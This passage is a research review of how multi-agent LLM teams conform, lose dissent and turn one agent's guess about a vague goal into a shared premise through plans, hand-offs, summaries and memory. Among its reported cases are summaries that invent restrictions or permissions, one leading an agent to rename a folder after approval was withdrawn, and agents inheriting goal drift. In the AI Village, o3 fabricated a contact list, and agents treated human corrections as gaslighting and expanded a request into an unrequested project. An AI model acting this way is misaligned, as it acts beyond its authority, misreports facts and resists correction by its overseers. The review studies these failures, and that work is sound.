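With Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 percentage points while accuracy fell slightly, though for Llama the fall could be due to chance. With Ministral, accuracy fell and agreement did not rise. Debate still beat a single agent's first attempt in four of the six cases, so someone who compared debate only with a single agent might conclude that discussion had helped.

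As a further check, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave agents the reasoning of peers working on unrelated problems. On the mathematics questions, Qwen did better with this irrelevant reasoning (63.2%) than with reasoning about the question itself (58.8%).

Teams often voted for a wrong answer even though at least one agent had given the right one. On the science and logic questions, at least one of the ten Llama agents gave the right answer 69% of the time, but the team's vote was right only 45% of the time. Lucky guesses explain part of this gap, since each question had only four options. A few peers were enough to produce conformity. On mathematics, Qwen agents adopted the most common earlier answer 69% of the time when they read two peers and 73% when they read nine.

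Debate can also make teams that combine different models less accurate. Wynn and colleagues tested ten three-agent combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On common-sense questions, all ten scored lower after debate than with a vote on their first answers, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On school mathematics, six of the ten scored higher after debate. Across the experiments, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

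All these models are small or old by current standards, and an agent could check the answers to the mathematics questions but not what a manager meant. So a team may agree more firmly on reading A after a discussion without having learned anything about the manager.

### When a right minority can win

These results don't explain why some teams recover from a wrong majority and others don't. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model with four probabilities. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement, either of which can be right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees what several others stated in the round before.

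1. If the majority it sees agrees with its private answer, the agent states that answer.
2. If the majority disagrees, the agent withholds its answer with probability *c* and states the majority's answer instead.
3. An agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*. This is internalization.
4. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it. The probability is *ρ* times the share of visible statements that disagree with it.
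5. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

Consider one agent with the right answer in a large team where everyone else is wrong. If it speaks up, its statement makes some of the others reconsider, and on average *ρr* of them move to the right answer. But the agent faces unanimous disagreement, so it may also reconsider and lose the right answer, with probability *ρ*(1 − *r*). The difference is the net correction:

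*g* = *ρr* − *ρ*(1 − *r*) = *ρ*(2*r* − 1)

If the agent withholds its answer, nobody else changes, and it loses the right answer with probability *a*. On balance, the number of right agents grows if (1 − *c*)*g* is greater than *ca*. This is the case when *c* is below a critical rate:

*c*∗ = *g*/(*g* + *a*)

If *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, then *g* = 0.6 and the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, each right agent adds a net 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.27 agents, so the minority grows. If they withhold 80% of the time, the net change is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.28, and the minority dies out.

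Withholding does lasting harm only when combined with internalization. If *a* is 0, the critical rate is 1, because agents that keep their private answers can still state them later. Withholding makes it harder for a team to recover from a wrong majority, but it does not endanger a team that already agrees on the right answer, provided *g* is positive.

### Testing the model

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on a simulated hiring panel. Five agents chose between two candidates, and the stronger candidate was the one with more favourable findings overall. A briefing for the whole panel listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. The findings that put the stronger candidate ahead were in the agents' private notes. In each of three rounds, an agent made a public recommendation and could share one note. The researchers used a separate prompt to collect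 the agent's private answer, telling it that nobody would see its reply.

Mansuri and colleagues counted an agent as withholding whenever it stated the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round. This count includes agents that had changed their minds, so not every agent counted was hiding a disagreement.

As the model predicts, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above their own critical rate. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, which required agents to combine facts from several documents, the relationship was unclear.

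To test for cause and effect, the researchers also overwrote the public statements of four models. When every agent had to state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. When every agent had to state its private answer, the benefit grew only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already stated their private answers, so the requirement gave the team no new information.

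All six models tested gained more from discussion with step-by-step reasoning off, or at its lowest setting, than with it on. Net correction was also higher, while internalization was the same or lower. Models that reasoned tended to share notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, used shared evidence less well but gave the team more of the decisive evidence, and it gained more from discussion.

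This seems to conflict with the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, in which reasoning halved conformity. But their agents had already found the right answer to each question, and reasoning could lead them back to it. Most agents on the hiring panel had private notes that slightly favoured the right candidate, but with the briefing included, they saw more findings for the wrong one. Careful reasoning from everything they could see would confirm the majority's mistake. An agent with a vague task is probably more like the agents on the panel.

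The model also underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority, because it has no step in which a new fact enters the discussion. Most of the unexpected recoveries happened when facts from private notes reached the rest of the team.

### Applying the model to a vague task

Mansuri and colleagues didn't test vague tasks, so applying their model to the customer list is an inference. Suppose the manager means B, most of the team has settled on A, and nothing in any agent's context indicates which she meant. An agent that reconsiders can only reread the same sentence. If it has no preference between the readings, it chooses B half the time, so *r* is 0.5, *g* is 0 and the critical rate is 0. A minority in favour of B then doesn't tend to grow even if every agent is completely candid, and any withholding that leads to internalization makes it shrink.

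A shared habit makes matters worse. If agents choose A in 90% of cases when they reconsider, *r* is 0.1 and, with *ρ* = 1, *g* is −0.8. Open discussion then gradually shrinks the minority. If the manager had meant A, *r* would be 0.9, and the same discussion would look like a team correcting its mistakes.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the model. If managers who mean A and managers who mean B write the same words and leave the same files, the team will behave the same way for both. Let *s* be the share of runs in which it settles on A. It is right in a share *s* of the runs for managers who mean A and 1 − *s* for those who mean B. If 60% of managers mean A, its overall success rate is

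0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 + 0.2*s*

The team's chance of choosing the correct reading is never more than 60%, which the team reaches by always choosing A. Discussion can't improve on that, however honest or intelligent the agents are. If nobody knows which reading is more common, the team can't be sure of choosing the better default.

In practice, agents often have some clue to the intended reading. A folder may hold an old complaint, or the lead may have seen an earlier message that it didn't pass on. When agents can see such a clue, reconsidering can favour the intended reading, and *r* rises above 0.5. If *r* reaches 0.8, the critical rate returns to about 0.55 and candour matters again. Discussion can then help, but only if the agent with the clue shares it.

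### When only one agent has the clue

Psychologists have studied this situation in people since 1985, using hidden profile tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, and the facts that would reveal the right one are spread among individual members. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 analysis of many such studies, which found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone had than on facts only one member had. They were also much less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had every fact.

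Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which the relevant facts are split among agents. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two have facts about a supply truck and a fire that count against the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice, but no agent can work this out from its own facts.

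Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so in 80.7%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. Human groups scored 38.5% and individuals with all the facts scored 60.4%, compared with 23.3% for groups of GPT-4.1 agents and 73.3% for single agents with all the facts.

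The agents' main difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. The researchers tried several remedies with GPT-4.1:

| Change | Tasks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt says that agents may have different information | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| Prompt tells agents to share everything | 3 | 23% | 47% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 18 | 4% | 24% |
| Every agent's first message includes all its facts | 18 | 4% | 93% |

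The agents drew the right conclusion once they had the facts, but longer discussion didn't reliably bring the facts out. On the three tasks, accuracy peaked at 23% after 15 rounds and fell to 13% after 20. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although each of these figures comes from only five to seven tasks.

The strength of a clue also affects whether an agent shares it. Mansuri and colleagues found that agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out an option, and most on a set of medical cases, where even the crucial finding was weak compared with the evidence everyone shared. An old complaint about customers who never buy anything is probably a fairly weak clue, because somebody once minding doesn't show that the manager has lapsed customers in mind this week.

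### Whether better models solve the problem

Anthropic ran its own hidden profile experiment in August 2026. Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with 400 runs per model. Groups on Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time on every model. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with intelligence.

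This is the best evidence that more capable agents can share and use scattered facts. But it comes largely from one model, Mythos 5, which did far better than the rest, and its groups still chose wrongly in about 15% of runs. Li and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's performance in groups and either its size or its accuracy when working alone. The GPT-5 models they tested reasoned well when given all the facts but did little better in groups than smaller models.

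The finding that reasoning reduces the benefit of discussion doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Mansuri and colleagues changed one setting within each model, while Anthropic compared models that differ in many ways, including their training. The hiring panel also restricted agents to a recommendation and one note per round, so an agent couldn't explain why its note mattered or ask what information the others had. Li and colleagues noticed that the most successful models pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for missing facts. Capability seems to help when it changes what agents ask and share, whereas thinking longer about facts they all have may only make them surer of the wrong answer.

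Anthropic adds that all its models understood in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but didn't tend to act on this without a prompt.

A team with a vague task also has to notice that there is a decision to make. In these experiments, every agent already knows this, because the prompt contains the options and an instruction for the group to choose. An agent that finds the complaint while working through the customer list has a plan that already states the goal, so it has to realise that the choice between A and B is still open before it can share the complaint as evidence for B.

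## How a guess becomes a premise through shared records

An agent that joins work on the customer list late may never discuss the goal with the other agents. It can instead take the goal from files they have written, even if no one has argued for that goal. An agent may first record a guess in those files as one possibility, and after a few rewrites the guess may be recorded as the task.

### Four records of one guess

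Suppose the first agent notices that "clean up the customer list" could mean two things and thinks removing duplicates is the more likely meaning. The table shows what happens to this guess in four kinds of record that agent teams keep.

| Place | What an agent writes there | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's reasoning | "This perhaps means duplicates, though it could mean lapsed customers." | Nothing |
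| Shared plan | "Goal: remove duplicates." | "Perhaps" and the other reading |
| Hand-off to a new agent | "Merge the duplicates in rows 1 to 2,000." | The manager's sentence |
| Summary of the new agent's work | "Task: merge duplicates. Rows 1 to 1,400 done." | Any sign of who set the task |
| Memory file for later jobs | "Remove duplicates from customer lists before a launch." | The fact that this began with one job |

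The plan leaves out the doubt, but an agent that also has the manager's instruction can compare the two and notice that the plan is narrower. The new agent can't do this because it has only the hand-off, which leaves out the instruction. The memory file may do harm long after Friday. If another manager asks for a clean-up next month, an agent will find a rule in the file that seems to settle what the manager wants before it notices that the request is unclear.

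### Why the doubt stays behind

An agent would write the same line in the plan whether it was 51% or 99% sure of reading A. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this is a general weakness of hand-offs, because tools and other agents need a definite query, command or goal. The agent has to commit to one, and the result doesn't show how close the decision was. The paper is mainly a position paper, but it includes a small experiment in which models placed less unwarranted trust in earlier output when it came with a signal of its uncertainty.

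A confidence score alone may not be enough because, as *LProp* (2026) points out, it leaves out the alternatives. If the plan listed "remove duplicates (60% sure)", an agent that came across the complaint about customers who never buy anything would know that the goal was doubtful, but not that the complaint bears on it. If the plan instead listed "duplicates or lapsed customers, not yet confirmed", the agent would know what to look for.

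### What summaries add

When an agent's context fills up, the software usually has the agent write a summary, deletes most of the history, and lets the agent continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether these summaries contain rules that nobody gave. The tasks included removing duplicate customer records, publishing reports and fixing code. A separate list showed which actions needed approval. The agent that continued the work did not see the user's request again, so it knew the task only from the summary.

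In new tasks, two small models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and a permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are probably too low, because the AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged.

Chu traced 64 invented restrictions in an earlier set of tasks. In 46 cases, the agent had already linked the action with approval in its reasoning, often as a guess such as "I might need approval". The agents' standing instructions contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence specifying where such requirements come from cut the share of summaries with an invented restriction from 5.0% to 1.8% in those tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% in new ones. Much as in the customer list, a vague instruction was followed by a guess and then a firm rule, although these rules concerned permissions rather than the goal.

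It is less clear how much the invented sentences changed what the next agent did. In the main planned test, agents that read an invented restriction asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs. When harmless filler replaced the restriction, they asked in 119, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that had the full history asked in only 51. Deleting a wrong sentence does not bring back information the summary left out, such as which target the agent was allowed to publish to. Similarly, deleting "Goal: remove duplicates" from a summary would not restore the manager's words.

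False permissions seemed to have more effect. One summary recorded that a colleague had approved renaming a folder but omitted that he later withdrew his approval, and the next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Across two sets of runs, replacing such sentences reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120, and agents with the full history took none. Chu pooled these sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 in 48.

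### Summaries of summaries

Long jobs need several hand-offs, and each new summary often builds on the last one. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how this affects performance in 56 small text games. The rules were hidden, and the agents had to work out even the goal, although marks on the screen showed how close they had come to it. In the basic version, eight agents each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of five over the last four plays, for the ten games where its notes lost the most.

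| What each new player had | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the record of all games so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier games (one agent played all eight) | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every game. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note instead of the record lowered it by another 1.82 points, or 70% of the total loss. Over all 56 games the losses were smaller, with average scores of 4.41 for a single agent, 4.16 for notes based on the record, and 3.77 for notes based on previous notes.

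False statements in notes tended to stay there. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the next note repeated a false statement in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16%. With GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 49% and 20%. However, only 4% to 6% of the rules in late notes were false.

Liu also asked players to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open. This didn't help (1.57, compared with 1.65), although such a ledger could keep guesses marked as uncertain. Those players had mostly not worked out the rules yet, so they may not have been able to identify what to list as open. A ledger might be more useful to an agent that has noticed two readings of "clean up", because it can list both.

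The full record would also help the customer-list team less than it helped the players, whose record contained evidence from which an agent could infer the goal. The team's record may contain only the manager's sentence. A later agent could learn from it that the question was open, but not how to answer it.

Passing text along a chain of models doesn't always make it worse. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three different models took turns writing about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first text to 0.272 in the last (0 would mean none), while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the models knew these subjects well enough to correct one another. But an agent that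 has only the hand-off lacks the original question, and no agent knows from its training which reading this manager meant.

### A model of how a claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* models mathematically how a whole team comes to adopt one unsupported claim. In this model, an agent has adopted a claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it. An agent that merges records without mentioning the goal has therefore adopted reading A, but one that quotes the goal to reject it has not.

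Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. The model has two further quantities:

- *β*, the spread, is the probability that reading one agent that holds the claim makes another agent adopt it in the next round.
- *δ*, the decay, is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks an outside source.

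The probability for the next round is then

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*))]

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that don't hold it yet. The product over all the agents *j* that agent *i* reads is the chance that none of them passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does. If *β* is 0.37, an agent adopts the claim with probability 0.37 after reading one convinced teammate and with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 0.84, after reading four.

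While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

*βρ* > *δ*

where *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network. This number measures how strongly a network feeds its own output back into itself. To find it for a simple team, give every agent the number 1. In each round, replace an agent's number with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads. The average factor by which the numbers grow per round, in the long run, is the spectral radius.

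In a team of five where everyone reads everyone else, each agent adds up four numbers, so the numbers go from 1 to 4 to 16 and *ρ* is 4. If four agents read only a hub and the hub reads all four, the numbers quadruple every two rounds and *ρ* is 2. In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0. The second agent's number drops to 0 a round later, and after five rounds every number is 0, so *ρ* is 0.

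The researchers estimated *β* and *δ* from teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each structure.

| Structure | *ρ* | *β* | *δ* | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with all | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Hub and four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

For the all-with-all team, *βρ* is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, almost 60 times *δ*. Starting from one agent that certainly holds the claim, the full formula gives average shares of 49%, 78%, 92%, 96% and 97% after one to five rounds. Self-correction alone couldn't stop the early growth, because *δ* is a probability and can't exceed 1, which is still below 1.48. With *δ* at 0.025, *β* would have to fall below 0.00625 to stop it.

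### Why the chain doesn't escape

The claim reached 92% of agents in the chain, even though *βρ* is zero there and the condition predicts no growth. The condition describes claims that grow through feedback loops, which a chain doesn't have, but a claim can still travel once from one end to the other. Five agents need only four hand-offs, each with a 92% chance of success in every round. If only the first agent holds the claim at the start, the formula gives an average of 93% of agents holding it after four rounds.

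In a chain, the claim would eventually die out, because no other agent passes it back to the first agent once that agent has dropped it. But at a decay of 0.005 per round, the first agent has an even chance of still holding the claim after 138 rounds, so the claim could still be there when the manager launches on Friday.

The formula is better at explaining why structure matters than at predicting how many agents will believe something, so the fitted numbers need caution. The researchers tracked the spread of a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it if the codeword appeared in its output. An agent has no reason to object to a codeword, and repeating one doesn't commit the agent to anything. Each fit also estimated two numbers from only four observed changes and started every agent at the same level, which is unrealistic for a chain. If *β* measured only how readily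 an agent adopts a claim, it should be similar in all three structures, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. When the researchers fitted the formula to runs in which false claims concerned the actual task, its predictions were typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the codeword in the all-with-all team.

### Six frameworks and the role of the lead

*From Spark to Fire* also tracked an outdated notice about a change of data source through teams of three or four agents, built in each of six widely used frameworks.

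| Framework | Structure | Agents relying on the notice at the end |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Hub | 100% |
| CrewAI | Hub | 100% |
| AutoGen | All with all | 100% |
| CAMEL | All with all | 100% |

The notice spread one agent at a time in the chains, suddenly in the hub structures once the hub relied on it, and to everyone within three messages in the all-with-all teams. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. The notice is closer to a goal than the codeword is, because it was plausible and agents built on it. But it was still a factual claim about where the data was, which someone could have checked.

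In the hub structures, an error that began with the hub reached every agent in both frameworks, while one that began with another agent reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. In many agent teams the lead is both the hub and the author of the plan, so its guess about what the manager meant starts where it can spread furthest. If hubs filter out good information as they do errors, the lead may never pass on a teammate's evidence for reading B.

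The researchers also measured how much faulty text had accumulated before a correction, which rose from 1.0 rounds' worth at step 2 to 3.9 at step 6. They conclude that late corrections are harder, but this doesn't follow, because the amount would rise even if agents accepted every correction immediately. The measure does show how much work a team might have to redo.

### Tracking where a claim came from

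The researchers built a layer of software between the agents to limit the spread. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record pass, and a message that contradicts the record goes back to the agent that wrote it for rewriting. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts count as uncertain, and their treatment depends on the setting. The fast setting passes them on with a warning label, the balanced setting checks those from influential agents against a knowledge base, and the strict setting checks them all.

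The table gives averages over three frameworks in tests with false claims. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the price.

| Protection | Usable results free of the false claim | Tokens per such result | Time per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Layer, fast | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
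| Layer, balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Layer, strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The fast setting provided most of the benefit. The strict setting added five percentage points but used 2.7 times as many tokens. Letting the layer flag false claims but not block them had little effect, with 3.1% of final results free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without the layer.

The layer should instead class a goal nobody set as uncertain. "The goal is to remove duplicates" neither follows from the manager's sentence nor contradicts it, and no knowledge base could show whether it is true. The layer could, however, keep repetition from making the claim seem better supported. A third agent that cites the plan and the favourable review would still receive the goal with its warning label, since neither document adds a confirmed source. The label would preserve the first agent's "perhaps",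 but the researchers didn't test whether agents act on such a label when the claim is their own goal.

### Who reads whom, and how fast a team settles

A team's structure affects how quickly it agrees as well as how far a claim travels. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether 448 claims from a fact-checking website were true. In each round, an agent gave a verdict and a confidence score, and a formula combined these with the verdicts of the agents it could read, which the study calls its neighbours. The formula gave the agent's own verdict a weight *α* and each neighbour's a weight of 1 − *α*, both multiplied by confidence. If all are equally confident and the agent has *m* neighbours, its own verdict makes up this share of the total:

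*α*/(*α* + (1 − *α*)*m*)

At *α* = 0.75, an agent with two neighbours gives its own verdict 60% of the weight, so both neighbours together can't overrule it. With six neighbours, its share falls to 33%, and five who disagree can overrule it. An agent can therefore lose its independence simply because the team adds it to more conversations.

With GPT-4o and *α* at 0.75, teams needed 5.1 rounds to agree when each agent had two neighbours and 3.4 when each had six. Accuracy rose from 79% to 85%, though the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. While more connections did not make teams less accurate on average, Han and colleagues found that agents with many neighbours and little weight on their own verdict were more often wrong with high confidence. In teams with a hub, the hub agreed more with agents running its own model than with agents running another, even when the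 other model was stronger.

In one case, a weak interpretation gained acceptance through repetition. Four of the seven agents initially made the false claim that spiders in danger run towards people for protection, with confidence between 0.59 and 0.63. The others suggested that a frightened spider heads for the nearest cover, which might happen to be a person. By the third round, all seven accepted the claim, with confidence between 0.71 and 0.80. One agent's stated reason was that "network agreement justifies the conclusion".

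The formula alone would not have caused this change, because applying it to the first verdicts leaves all four correct agents' verdicts unchanged for any value of *α*. The change presumably came from what the models wrote after reading each other. The "nearest cover" idea gave the agents a way to read the claim as true, much as "clean up means duplicates" gives the manager's sentence a definite meaning, but they received no new evidence for it between the rounds. This is a single example on a question of fact, and the models in the study are old, but it shows that even a correct majority can abandon its answer for a reading that only sounds like an explanation.

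### Continuing another agent's mistake

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, directly tested whether an agent adopts a wrong goal from the record of an earlier agent's work. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund under standing instructions to maximise profit, while messages from others pressed them to favour low-emission stocks. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1. When all the money was invested, the score equalled the share in stocks that served the wrong goal.

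Drift stayed close to zero for 30 steps in seven newer models from four companies, but not in the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length usually recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal.

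An agent's own record can have the same effect. When the researchers changed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. So if the manager edited her instruction halfway through the job without telling the team, some agents might follow the record of their work instead of the new text.

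These experiments concern goals, unlike most of the evidence on agent teams. But the instructions stated the goal clearly and stayed in the context throughout, so an agent that drifted could still read its original goal. Agents would probably follow the record more readily if they had only vague instructions to check it against, or if they had a hand-off and no original instructions at all.

GPT-5-mini drifted after taking over when its instructions were made vaguer by removing the explicit requirement to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. It had not drifted with the full wording. The change made little difference for most other models.

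The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first but faced pressure to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under that pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, but the agents' own values or the length of the record could also explain the difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist drift better.

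In another version of the trading task, the instructions told agents to reduce emissions first and switch to profit later. When newer models replaced the earlier agent ten steps after the switch was due, most identified the new goal and invested new money for profit. Yet they often kept the low-emission stocks the earlier agent had bought, although their instructions also covered existing holdings. An agent working on the customer list could make the same mistake. If the manager explained on Thursday that she had meant lapsed customers, the agent might correct the goal in the plan and delete those customers, but leave every merged record unchanged, including those of married couples whom an earlier agent had mistaken for duplicates.

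## What has been seen in agent teams at work

The experiments described so far isolate one or two steps of the process, such as guessing at a vague task, copying a teammate or continuing from another agent's notes. A working team can go through every step in a single job, so records of real jobs could show whether a guess about the goal persists from one agent's plan to a finished result that nobody wanted.

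### The contact list

In the AI Village, agents from several companies work together on open-ended goals, each with its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. In the first half of 2025, while the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents came to accept it as real. The organisers' own account is Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement" and estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to it. The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so this was at least four days of work. The agents eventually held the event, and 23 people came.

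According to Tekofsky, when o3 couldn't find real data, it habitually wrote plausible placeholder data and later treated the placeholders as real. A single agent could therefore start relying on its own guess before any teammate had confirmed it.

The false belief was about a resource, not the goal. The case shows that a whole team can act for days on something one agent made up, but it does not show that a team would do the same with a made-up goal.

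Tekofsky also warns against generalising. The Village shows that a behaviour can happen, but another run might turn out entirely differently. It has only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so nobody can tell how much of o3's behaviour came from the model rather than its history. The organisers eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread invented information for months. They had not seen GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, invent resources or abandon its goals as o3 did.

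Some group problems persist in newer models. Kozobarich describes a game in which the agents voted out a teammate, Claude Code, after a technical failure. When an administrator explained the failure the next day, the agents acknowledged the explanation but let their vote stand, and one later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". In another incident, which may be the contact list case again, agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them so, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting.

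Kozobarich adds that agents usually accept human corrections, and both disputes were about facts the agents had their own records of. Agents would probably resist less if a manager corrected them about her own goal.

### When the goal itself was open

An episode that Kozobarich describes comes closer to an invented goal. The Village agents had a new tool for asking people to do tasks in the physical world, and were encouraged to brainstorm uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents kept adding to the idea and called each other's suggestions "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived". Within five minutes they had planned the Global Data Mosaic, with time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, and o3 immediately started on a flowchart for it.

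In this episode, an open brief led to a proposal that only other agents praised, and a request for ideas became a project nobody had ordered. However, the brief invited ambitious ideas, so it may have had no definite intended reading for the agents to miss. Kozobarich attributes the failure to accumulation, in which each addition made sense given the one before. The customer-list team, by contrast, makes a single choice between two ordinary readings. Its mistake is also harder to notice, because a list without duplicates looks fine, while anyone glancing at the Mosaic would see that it had gone too far.

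In a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AIs. They put more effort into making the donations verifiable than into reaching donors, partly because their rules forbade cold contact. The goal of raising money was clear, but the agents had come to share a theory that distrust was the obstacle, and they worked on reducing it instead.

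In a clearer misreading, a single agent, Gemini 3 Pro, had to reach "inbox zero" and archived every email at once. Like "clean up", the phrase can mean either dealing with each item or just the tidy result. The organisers also report that OpenAI's models neglected assigned goals for weeks in favour of spreadsheets, but this is abandoning a goal rather than misreading it.

The organisers compared agents with and without shared information once, in a contest to play the most games in a week. When agents could share information, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. In a repeat without shared information, agents stayed with whichever game they had started with. Communication therefore changed how agents pursued an open goal, in this case for the better. But the comparison covers only choices of game and scores,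 not what each agent thought the contest required.

### What failure studies can detect

Researchers measure how often teams fail in a particular way by collecting many records and sorting the failures by type. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from more than 200 runs of seven agent frameworks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers debates, and *PARLEY* covers pairs of agents solving puzzles. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that write a whole program from a list of requirements.

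| Study | Sample | Main shares | Can it separate one agent's misreading from one that others confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Over 200 runs | Specification issues 41.8%, misalignment between agents 36.9%, verification 21.3% | No, it has no type for this |
| *Understanding Communication Failures* | 3,211 failed debates | Wrong framing kept after correction 62.1%, premature consensus 59.6% | Partly, because it follows each agent's answers by round |
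| *PARLEY* | 1,621 failures in 400 conversations | Verification failures 34.7% | In single transcripts, but not in the totals |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,000 unmet requirements | Overlooked 27.9%, misread 22.2% | No, it pools single agents and teams |

In the second row, one debate can have several failures, so the shares overlap. In the other rows, each failure counts once.

MAST's largest category includes agents that disobey a specification, repeat steps or lose the conversation history, so it is not simply a measure of vague instructions. If the customer-list team settled on the wrong reading, an analyst might record "fail to ask for clarification" for the first agent and "incorrect verification" for the reviewer. The totals would not show that both entries belonged to one shared mistake. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends this kind of list to agents that each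 hold private information. It adds "silent lead" and "scope distortion", which it treats as more specific forms of two MAST failures, failing to ask for clarification and disobeying the task.

The debate study comes closest to tracking confirmation. Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the failed debates and the 500 successful ones used for comparison, but wrong framing persisted in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. The groups differed mostly in whether they recovered from mistakes. The size of the framing gap warrants caution, because a debate that keeps a wrong framing to the end will usually get the answer wrong too, and because the researchers labelled the successful debates with a different prompt.

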